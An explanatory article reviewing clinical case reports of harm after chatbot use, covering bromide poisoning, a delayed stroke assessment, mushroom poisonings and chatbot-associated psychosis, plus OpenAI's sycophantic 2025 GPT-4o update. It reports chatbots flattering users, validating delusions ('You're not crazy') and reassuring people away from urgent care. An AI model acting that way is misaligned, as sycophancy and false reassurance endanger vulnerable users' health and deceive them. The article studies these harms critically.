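# Clinical Case Reports of Psychiatric and Medical Harm Linked to AI Chatbots

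## What a case report is and why chatbot harm may first appear in a clinic

An AI chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots for computer code, recipes, medical questions, company, and long private conversations about their lives. Since 2024, clinicians have published accounts of patients who came to harm after such use. Some of these patients followed a chatbot's advice and poisoned themselves or put off treatment they needed. Others became delusional or manic during long conversations.

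There are still few case reports, and in most it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed. They matter because a clinician examined the patient, asked about earlier illness and saw what happened under treatment, things that journalists and chatbot companies can rarely do.

### The clinical terms

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Psychosis*, a page for patients, lists two main symptoms: hallucinations, which are perceptions of things that are not there, and delusions. Psychiatrists also look for disorganised thinking. A man who hears strangers discussing him in an empty flat and barricades the door against them is psychotic. Psychosis is a state with many possible causes rather than a specific disease. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the causes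 include drug use, trauma, lost sleep, fever and schizophrenia.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with conviction despite clear evidence against it, such as that the neighbours are plotting to kill him. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis describes a clinical scale of conviction from 0 to 6. People in general typically score 1 or 2, a score of 3 to 5 marks an idea that causes trouble but that the person can still doubt, and only a 6 is a full delusion. Girgis thinks chatbots mostly strengthen a person's conviction in an existing idea and seldom plant a new one. He also calls psychosis at full conviction irreversible, by which he seems to mean that medication can control it but the person remains vulnerable to relapse. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because clinicians have published cases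 in which the delusions went away completely.

Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood, with high energy and little need for sleep. Someone in a manic episode might sleep two hours a night for a week, feel great, and put the family savings into a business he has just thought of. Mania can also cause delusions, often grandiose ones, so it can overlap with psychosis.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user regardless of the facts. Girgis gives the example of a user who says he is the Messiah and is told that he is indeed an extremely special person. The tendency comes at least partly from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write replies, rates them against several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. In April 2025 an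 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

### What a case report contains

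A case report is a published account of one patient, written by those who treated the patient. It gives the person's age and medical history, the symptoms and their order, the examination and tests, the treatment and the outcome. The authors then discuss what they think happened and what else could explain it.

A case that involved no chatbot shows why medical tests matter. *Psychosis as the Initial and Main Presentation of Graves' Disease* (Alanazi, Aljohani and colleagues, 2025) describes a 29-year-old woman with no earlier illness who heard voices and believed that others were persecuting her. Her eyes bulged slightly, and blood tests showed a severely overactive thyroid and the antibodies of Graves' disease, in which the immune system overstimulates the thyroid. Her symptoms disappeared on thyroid medication and a low dose of an antipsychotic. If she had also been spending her nights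 talking to a chatbot, a reporter could easily have blamed the chatbot, and few people outside a hospital would have thought to measure her thyroid hormones.

Reports about chatbots also include which model the patient used, for how long, and excerpts from the saved conversation. A case series describes several patients with a similar condition or exposure, without a comparison group. It can show a pattern, for instance that most of the patients had stopped sleeping, but it cannot give a rate of harm because nobody knows how many people used chatbots in the same way and stayed well.

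Despite these limits, medicine still studies single patients because they can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. A drug trial counts the harms its designers anticipated, in a few thousand people at most, over months. A doctor who sees something strange can report it without any prior theory. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had seen limb malformations in babies whose mothers took thalidomide. He asked whether other readers had seen the same. A letter like that proves little, but it is a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation. Such reports are if anything more important for general-purpose chatbots, because no regulator required clinical trials of them before their release.

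In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asks for research on chatbots through case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments with volunteers. He wants the case reports because press stories don't include an examination by someone able to assess the patient's symptoms and their connection to the chatbot.

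### What the company sees and what the clinic sees

A chatbot company has the text of its users' conversations. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the 0.07% as 560,000 people.

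Many of the people counted in that number may not be ill. When a condition is rare, even a good detector flags many people who do not have it, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 100 users in a million are psychotic, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 people, and about 8% of them will be psychotic. The chatbot may not have caused the illness in those who are ill, either. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia in the general population at about 1%, so if ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, about eight million of them would have the illness at some point in their lives even without a chatbot.

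OpenAI mostly doesn't know what happens to users after they stop chatting, and it published no figures on what became of the people it flagged. If a user stops because they have been admitted to a psychiatric ward, the company sees much the same thing as when a user stops for an ordinary reason, such as a holiday.

Having the text of conversations does not guarantee that anyone notices trouble in it, either. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally looked good, and gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. Within days, OpenAI identified the fault in the model's replies from early use and user feedback, but this monitoring could not show whether anyone had fallen ill.

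Clinicians see the illness but learn of the chatbot conversations only if someone mentions them. By August 2025, Sakata had admitted a dozen people that year with psychosis after long hours with chatbots. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most of them showed him transcripts on their phones and one brought a printout, while relatives told him about the others' chatbot use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months before she arrived at the emergency department. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old already in treatment who grew secretive and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. If their parents had been less watchful, clinicians might have recorded either case as ordinary psychosis.

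This makes a lack of reports from clinics hard to interpret. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read the news stories, but he says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that it never came. He concludes that chatbots very rarely set off psychosis in people with no history of it. His impression deserves some weight because he directs a digital psychiatry division and so is more likely than most to ask patients about chatbots. But emergency department staff who don't ask about chatbots would miss such a wave even if it came.

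López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers at UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The researchers hope to find markers in the text that predict a crisis, which companies could then build into their products.

### Two routes to harm

A chatbot can contribute to harm through advice or through conversation, and the two leave different evidence. When the harm comes from advice, a person asks a question, gets a bad answer, acts on it and is physically injured. The standard example is the man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about replacing table salt. One exchange may be enough to cause the injury. Laboratory tests can often measure the effect, and an expert can judge whether the answer was wrong.

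On the conversation route, the exchange itself shapes what a person believes or feels, usually over many messages. Blood tests can't detect this effect. The replies may cause harm without containing a plain factual error, for example by encouraging the person at the wrong moment.

Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, argues that beliefs and moods probably shift by different mechanisms. For delusions, he suspects a loop in which the user offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot confirms it, and the next thought goes a little further. For mania, he suggests that a chatbot might reinforce the elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, feed heightened sexual interest, and keep the person awake. To test this, he opened a new ChatGPT account and wrote as though he were becoming manic. The chatbot helped him draft a flirtatious message to a waitress, named his imaginary "astro-crypto"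 company AETHERIUM, and wrote a sales pitch for it. Østergaard concedes that this was a single conversation, held to prove a point, and that he may have steered the chatbot toward these replies. The test shows what such replies can look like, but a psychiatrist's simulation can't show whether they would worsen a real episode of mania.

The route describes how the chatbot contributed to the harm, which does not always match the hospital department that treats the patient. The bromide patient became psychotic, but the poisoning explains his psychosis, and the chatbot contributed by giving bad advice. Girgis thinks the more common form of "AI psychosis" may involve a chatbot persuading a person with schizophrenia to stop taking medication, which is also bad advice that leads to psychiatric harm. Both routes can occur in one patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were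 corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradict his doctors.

### From a hypothesis to the first journal reports

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people already prone to them. Dolan (2025) summarises his reasoning in *ChatGPT psychosis?*. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to something alive, while the user knows that it is a machine. Østergaard thought that this strain might feed delusions, especially if the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. He had no patients to describe, so he imagined some, such as one who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot and another who was convinced that he and ChatGPT had worked out a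 plan to save the planet's climate. He also urged clinicians to get to know chatbots so that they would understand what their patients were reacting to (quoted in MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*). Aarhus University reports that his concern began as a gut feeling after he had experimented with chatbots himself.

On 4 May 2025, *Rolling Stone* published a story about people whose partners and relatives had become absorbed in spiritual fantasies with ChatGPT. Tangermann relayed the story and the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, on the technology site Futurism. In June, *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day about whether the world was a simulation. According to Dolan, monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May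 and June.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released in the last week of April, was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot by itself explain conversations that ran for weeks or months. But earlier and later versions of GPT-4o may well have had a milder form of the same fault.

By 5 August, *Time* had used "AI Psychosis" in the headline of an article, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025). Østergaard had just finished a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). The cases came largely from emails sent to him by chatbot users, their relatives and journalists. These people were not independent witnesses, because they wrote after a month of heavy news coverage, and Østergaard himself asked for better evidence.

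Journals took longer. In October, *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) discussed the subject for German psychiatrists, but its examples still came from American newspapers. The first detailed report of delusions from clinical practice came at the end of the year, more than two years after the hypothesis and about seven months after the *Rolling Stone* story. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues knew of only one earlier case in the psychiatric literature, the bromide poisoning. As late as June 2026, Shah and Morrin wrote that most of what anyone knew about the phenomenon came from the news media.

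### The dispute over the name

The press had settled on "AI psychosis" before a journal had published a detailed case. It is a poor name for a clinical category because it sounds like a disease and hints at a cause. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on the 26-year-old, prefers "AI-associated psychosis". He calls the relation between chatbot and illness a chicken-and-egg problem, and López González sets out the three possibilities Sarma sees. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the frequent showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may instead bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lost sleep or certain drugs can. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness that would have developed anyway.

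Pierre and colleagues similarly distinguish AI-exacerbated from AI-induced psychosis, and they do not claim to know which their own patient had. Torous and two co-authors classify cases by the chatbot's role. It can be the catalyst of a new illness, the amplifier of an existing one, the co-author of a developing plan or story, or merely the object of a delusion, as when a patient credits it with supernatural powers. Torous complains in the Harvard Gazette that any psychosis involving AI now gets the same label, so that people whom a chatbot really did make ill, if there are any, are hard to pick out from the rest.

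Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, make the opposite choice. They adopt "AI-induced psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision", meaning that it is more exact about causes, but a few lines later they add that "induced" describes the experience and does not assert a cause. These two claims are hard to reconcile. In medicine "induced" ordinarily means "caused by", as in "drug-induced", and most readers will take it that way despite the disclaimer. Other authors keep the popular name and add a caution. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use "AI psychosis" strictly as a descriptive label, while Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term for both "induced" and "associated" psychosis.

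The term "AI-associated psychosis" assumes the least about cause. It means psychosis that begins or worsens during chatbot use, so a clinician can apply it based on timing alone. But it also includes patients whose schizophrenia was developing anyway and who happened to fixate on a chatbot, so there will always be more AI-associated cases than people whom a chatbot made ill.

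## Case reports of physical harm after chatbot advice

When a person is hurt by following bad advice, doctors can usually identify the injury, but finding out what the advice was can be much harder. Doctors in the United States measured the poison in one man's blood but never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. In a Swiss case, doctors had access to the patient's conversation, but he went home after two days with no lasting damage.

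### Sodium bromide in place of salt

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history, and at first he mentioned no medicines or supplements. His physical examination and tests for alcohol and drugs were normal, but his blood chemistry was severely abnormal, so doctors admitted him to a medical ward to monitor and correct it.

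He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. He told them he followed several dietary restrictions and distilled his own water at home. Within the first day he grew more paranoid, began to see and hear things that weren't there, and tried to escape. The hospital then held him involuntarily and gave him the antipsychotic risperidone, eventually at 3 mg a day.

The man had bromism, or bromide poisoning. Doctors in the early twentieth century knew it well because many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts. Eichenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that bromism contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time. It became rare after the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989, so doctors who trained after that may never have seen a case.

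### The laboratory clue

Blood is electrically neutral, so its positive and negative ions must balance. Routine tests measure only some of these ions. Doctors check the balance with the anion gap, which is the concentration of sodium (the main positive ion) minus the combined concentration of chloride and bicarbonate (the two main negative ones). The result is normally positive, often around 10 milliequivalents per litre, because blood also contains negative particles that the sum leaves out, such as the protein albumin. This patient's sodium was 141, his chloride 126 and his bicarbonate 36:

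141 − (126 + 36) = −21

The measured chloride and bicarbonate together carried 21 units more negative charge than the sodium could balance. If the readings were correct, some other positive ion had to make up the difference, and very few could reach that concentration in a living person. A measurement error was more likely, most obviously in the chloride, which was above the normal range of 98 to 108. When chloride really is that high, bicarbonate usually falls to compensate, but this man's bicarbonate was high too.

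The hospital measured chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor whose voltage depends on the amount of chloride in the sample. Bromide ions have the same charge as chloride ions and a similar size, so the electrode also responds to bromide. A large amount of bromide produces a falsely high chloride reading.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the error. A dedicated test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. That is about 230 times the limit, or 21 millimoles per litre. If the patient's other negative ions came to the usual 10 or so, the true chloride was about 141 − 36 − 21 − 10 = 74. The man was short of chloride, then, which agrees with the doctors' own interpretation. The electrode gave 126, which is 52 too high, so each bromide ion must have counted as about two and a half chloride ions. This overcounting is what gave the poison away.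 Had each bromide ion counted only once, the chloride reading would have been 95 and the anion gap a normal 10. (The estimate assumes that the two blood samples came from about the same time.)

Very high levels of salicylate, the active substance in aspirin, or of blood fats can also distort a chloride reading, but the patient's levels of both were normal. After consulting a poison control centre, the doctors concluded that bromism was the most likely explanation. Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that the doctors recognised bromism in the laboratory results only after learning about the exposure. According to the case report, however, they suspected bromide from the blood tests before the man was well enough to tell them about the salt. The diagnosis therefore doesn't depend on his account of using ChatGPT.

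Toxicologists have used high chloride readings as a clue to bromide poisoning for years. The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology's *Historical QOD 12/19/08* (2008), a question of the day, gives a reading above 115 as a hint of bromide and cites a 1997 report of bromism from drinking too much cola. Rayamajhi (2023) describes a patient with a negative anion gap and a bromide level of 1,100 mg/L, then 1,600 on a repeat test, with no clear history of exposure. A colour-based method of measuring chloride gave a lower figure, which exposed the error in the original chloride reading. So people can become severely poisoned with bromide in other ways, and their doctors don't always find the source.

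Doctors treat bromide poisoning with intravenous saline. The kidneys handle bromide much as they handle chloride, so the chloride in the saline helps flush the bromide out. Over three weeks in hospital, the man's chloride and anion gap returned to normal and his psychosis faded. His doctors tapered him off risperidone before he left, and two weeks later he was still stable without it.

As he improved, he described new acne, small red growths on his skin, tiredness, poor sleep and slight unsteadiness, all of which fit bromism. He had been eating a very restricted vegetarian diet and lacked vitamin C, folate and vitamin B12. A lack of B12 can itself cause psychosis, which complicates any formal assessment of cause. Still, the very high level of bromide in his blood and his recovery after its removal leave little reason to doubt the main diagnosis.

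### What ChatGPT told the patient

The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. For three months, he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He said he did this after consulting ChatGPT, where he had read that bromide can replace chloride.

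Eichenberger and colleagues guess that the swap was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". They had no access to the chat log, and they acknowledge that nobody will ever know for certain what ChatGPT replied. It may have recommended sodium bromide as a seasoning, which would have been dangerously wrong. Or it may have listed bromide among chemical substitutes for chloride, in which case the chemistry was sound and the man misapplied it, although a good answer would have warned him not to eat it. Developers would need different remedies for these two failures.

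The doctors concluded from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. It included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. They presume that a medical professional would have asked. The test makes the man's account believable but does not establish what he read, because he may have worded his question differently, used ChatGPT 4.0, or mentioned food, which the doctors' question, as they describe it, did not.

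Others have tried to repeat the exchange. Reporters at the technology site 404 Media asked ChatGPT various questions about the two salts, and Futurism writes that it readily recommended sodium bromide. In October 2026 the writer Sam Illingworth put the question to four chatbots. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth reports that none suggested bromide, but objects to what the answers left out. Illingworth calls it the man's own question, but the man's wording is lost. The result is encouraging about newer chatbots but has no bearing on what an older one told this patient.

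When journalists asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson referred them to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). That seems beside the point, because the man was changing his diet, not treating a condition. The survey *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* found that people most often asked ChatGPT about beauty products, vitamins and dietary supplements, and its authors suspect that users see these subjects as low-risk. A substitute for table salt probably looks just as harmless, and few people would think to ask a doctor about it.

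Much of the press coverage omitted the uncertainty. VICE states flatly that ChatGPT told the man to replace table salt with sodium bromide. The Jerusalem Post writes that it did so without specific health warnings, but the doctors had observed this in their own test, not in the man's conversation. Red Hot Cyber's *A 60-year-old man was hospitalized for three weeks following ChatGPT’s medical advice* (2025) describes a New Yorker who cut out nearly all salt and developed dangerously low sodium. This could be a separate case, but it is more likely a garbled version of the same one, because the age and length of stay match and the article appeared six days after the case report. The patient in the case report had normal sodium, and his doctors worked in Seattle, according to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025).

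### A delayed stroke assessment

The Swiss case is older, and part of its chat log survives. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. He had undergone a catheter ablation four days before he reached hospital. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart and destroys small areas of tissue to stop the irregular rhythm. He was taking the blood thinner rivaroxaban as prescribed. He then began to have short episodes of double vision.

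The man contacted the doctor who had performed the procedure. The doctor called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they came back, the man was already wondering about a stroke. He found the doctor's explanation unsatisfactory and turned to ChatGPT 3.5. He later admitted hoping for a less serious explanation that would save him the trip to hospital.

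He asked ChatGPT, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" It answered that it was. The excerpt Saenger and colleagues published lists medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve irritation as possible causes, and does not mention stroke. It advises the user to inform the attending physician, but ends with the reassurance that such disturbances are mostly temporary and soon improve on their own. The man was relieved and stayed at home.

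About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. A neurologist found tingling, reduced sensation and some clumsiness in his left hand. These symptoms scored 1 out of 42 on a stroke scale. Neither a CT scan nor an MRI the next morning showed dead brain tissue, and his symptoms disappeared within an hour of his arrival at the stroke unit. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), in which part of the brain briefly loses its blood supply. Monitoring showed that his atrial fibrillation had returned. The doctors changed his blood thinner, added other drugs, and sent him home after two days with no symptoms.

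A day's delay matters even when a TIA clears up completely, because the risk of a full stroke is highest in the first days afterwards. The man ran that risk but avoided a full stroke. VICE instead reported that he waited too long and then had a mini-stroke that immediate care would have prevented. Nothing in the case report supports this. His earlier episodes of double vision may also have been TIAs, and nobody can say whether going to hospital a day sooner would have prevented the last one.

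Saenger and colleagues also tested what would have happened if the man had asked about a stroke directly. When they entered "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?", ChatGPT this time acknowledged that a stroke was possible and urged the user not to delay seeking care. The man had thought of a stroke himself but had not used the word in his question.

The comparison is instructive, but the new version changed two things. It named a stroke and made clear that the person asking had the symptoms, and either change might have produced the warning. The authors print only one answer to each question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try. They also put both questions to Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Bard's reply to the patient's original wording mentioned tiny blood clots and advised seeing a doctor right away, although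 it too said that the problem usually clears up by itself. A different chatbot might therefore have sent him to hospital, even in response to his vague question.

This evidence supports saying that ChatGPT contributed to the delay, but the paper's title says the delay was "caused by ChatGPT". The abstract also speaks of an erroneous diagnosis, although ChatGPT answered a general question and did not diagnose anything. Its answer was more or less accurate but left out the possibility that mattered most for someone who had just had a heart procedure. The title is right only if the man would have gone to hospital without using ChatGPT. He might have, since his doctor had told him to seek help if the symptoms returned, and he decided against it after reading ChatGPT's answer. But the same doctor had also called the symptoms harmless, and the man was looking for a reason to stay at home. Saenger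 and colleagues themselves say that relief may have stopped him from asking further questions.

The patient described the doctors' explanation as partly incomprehensible and ChatGPT's answer, which was less accurate, as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

### Accounts from outside the journals

Both journal reports concern versions of ChatGPT that are now several generations old. Most of the more recent accounts come from newspapers, poison centres and lawsuits, and some have been checked much more thoroughly than others. VICE describes a Moroccan man who asked ChatGPT about a growth near his anus. ChatGPT mentioned haemorrhoids and a procedure that ties them off with a rubber band. He tried the procedure on himself with thread and was hospitalised in agony. The growth turned out to be a 3-centimetre genital wart. The clinical detail suggests that a doctor wrote up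 the case, but VICE names no source.

Mistaken advice about mushrooms is unusually easy to verify, because an expert can identify the mushroom afterwards. In November 2025 a man of about 70 in Japan photographed wild mushrooms that he took for shiitake or a kind of oyster mushroom. An AI service identified them as one or the other and therefore edible, according to 112.ua's *AI in Japan advised edible mushrooms*. He had planned to show them to experts at a botanical garden, but he grilled and ate them first, and fell ill within half an hour. A natural history museum and a public health institute identified the mushrooms as the poisonous *Omphalotus japonicus*, which resembles both edible kinds, and the man recovered, Financial News reports. The press accounts don't name the AI service, so it may have been an image-recognition app rather than a chatbot. Health officials warned people not to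 identify mushrooms themselves, whether with AI or an illustrated guide, according to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025).

OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) describes a person who asked Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, to identify wild mushrooms. Doubao misidentified them but gave explicit warnings. The user still ate a poisonous mushroom and suffered acute kidney failure. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so its details need checking. If they are right, the case weakens the argument that a health warning would have saved the man who took sodium bromide.

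Several accounts come from Indian hospitals, where doctors spoke to reporters about their patients. A 45-year-old man in Delhi took drugs meant to prevent HIV infection after a possible exposure. Medical Dialogues' *Delhi man self-administers HIV preventive drugs on AI advice, critical* reports that he bought a 28-day course from a chemist without a prescription and took it for seven days. He developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe drug reaction that destroys skin and the lining of the mouth and eyes. His doctors told NDTV that he had acted on a chatbot's advice and had no medical evaluation. Their diagnosis deserves trust, but their account of the chatbot's role relies on what the patient told them. The chemist who sold him the drugs also made the injury possible. Some patients have this reaction to properly prescribed drugs, so good advice would not have removed the risk entirely.

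Uma Kumar, who heads rheumatology at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, described a patient with severe internal bleeding. According to The Logical Indian's account, the patient had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for back pain at a chatbot's suggestion. Bleeding is a well-known side effect of these drugs, which people often take without a doctor's advice. Judging the chatbot's answer would require knowing the dose, what the patient had disclosed, and whether the answer mentioned bleeding.

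In the most serious of the Indian accounts, a kidney-transplant patient in Hyderabad stopped her post-transplant medicines at a chatbot's suggestion and lost the function of the new kidney, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1281*. A fuller account in the same database says that she was 30 and stopped her antibiotics after the chatbot told her she no longer needed them because her creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was normal. The difference matters because a transplant patient who stops the drugs that suppress the immune system is likely to reject the organ, while stopping antibiotics could lead to its loss less directly, through infection. Without knowing which drugs she stopped, nobody can say how the advice led to the damage. The database also lists a 62-year-old man with diabetes whose sodium fell dangerously after he followed a chatbot's plan to cut out salt completely.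 It presents both cases as allegations.

Harm from a delayed diagnosis is even harder to judge, because the disease was present before the patient consulted the chatbot. Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* (2025) describes Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irish former psychologist who had a persistent sore throat and trouble swallowing. He says ChatGPT reassured him for months before doctors diagnosed stage 4 cancer, the most advanced stage. Judging how much the delay harmed him would require knowing how far the tumour had spread when he first asked ChatGPT, and no doctor examined him then.

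### Poison centres and lawsuits

Poison centres' public statements so far contain more warnings than cases, although the centres ought to be a good source because they take calls about poisonings. In *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, written for the health system that runs a poison centre in Virginia, Drummond cites three cases: the Japanese mushrooms, the sodium bromide, and a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. ChatGPT had supposedly assured him that the mixture would "smooth out" his high. Drummond gives no source for the death. None of the three cases happened in Virginia, and two were already in the news, so the list is not independent evidence that the centre's callers are being harmed.

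Craig Smollin, San Francisco medical director of the California Poison Control System, argues in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that a chatbot can explain what a substance is but cannot safely judge an exposure, which depends on the person's age and weight and on the dose, timing and exact product. The bromide patient's doctors similarly complained that ChatGPT answered their test question without asking why they wanted to know. But Rutgers Health reports that when a pregnant woman asked an AI platform about a medicine she had taken by mistake, it told her to contact poison control. Diane Calello, who directs New Jersey's poison centre, thought this advice was the most interesting part of the case.

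Other people credit a chatbot with sending them to hospital. Bethany Crystal, a business consultant in New York, woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. She says that ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk (Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'* (2026)). Her story is about as well documented as Tierney's. Clinicians have much more reason to publish a poisoning than a case in which the patient arrived in good time, so harmful cases will be over-represented in the journals whatever the true balance of harm and benefit is.

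Lawsuits tend to give more detail, but one side selects all of it. In August 2026, MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) described a suit against OpenAI by Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who had used ChatGPT to understand his dizziness and unstable blood pressure. Winters alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly discouraged him from seeking emergency care, drew on his earlier questions about religion to assure him that he would recover, and advised him to stay largely immobile. He then had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and nearly died. Immobility is a known cause of such clots, so the alleged sequence is medically plausible, but whatever caused his dizziness could also have raised his risk of a clot. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations and repeats that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik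 etti* reports another suit, in which a user alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice damaged their mental health and put them in hospital.

No court has upheld either claim so far. If the Winters case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over the full conversations, an option the doctors who treated the man with bromism did not have.

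## Case reports of delusions and mania during chatbot use

Journals have published few reports of delusions or mania during chatbot use, nearly all of them since December 2025. Some of the psychiatrists in these cases could read what the chatbot had written, unlike the doctors in the bromide case, but only three reports quote the patient's chat log at length.

### A woman looking for her dead brother

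The 26-year-old woman described by Pierre and colleagues worked in medicine. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had never been psychotic or manic. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the report mentions no psychosis in the family. She had worked with large language models and had a good understanding of how they work, but she had never used a chatbot.

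She first used GPT-4o after being on call had left her with a 36-hour sleep deficit. She made some mundane requests and also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was supposed to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more and more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information, and told it to use "magical realism energy".

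ChatGPT's replies were mixed. They included warnings that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. ChatGPT also listed traces he had left online and wrote that emerging "digital resurrection" tools could let her make an AI that talked like him. That was roughly true. *AI Psychosis*, a newspaper column (Chong, 2025), mentions an American journalist who interviewed an AI avatar of a boy killed in a school shooting, which was made with his parents' support. But as the woman became convinced that her brother was waiting for her in digital form, ChatGPT wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." It added that the door was waiting for her to knock in the right rhythm. This reads like fiction, and she had asked for something close to that, but by then she was taking it literally.

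Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, talking fast and jumping from idea to idea. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night when she needed it. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out. She seems to have been admitted only about two nights after first using a chatbot, so not every case involves weeks or months of heavy use.

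After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted both of her earlier medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, told it to give her a form of psychotherapy, and talked with it at length about whether a man liked her. Her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", a phrase that suggests she knew she had been steering the older model.

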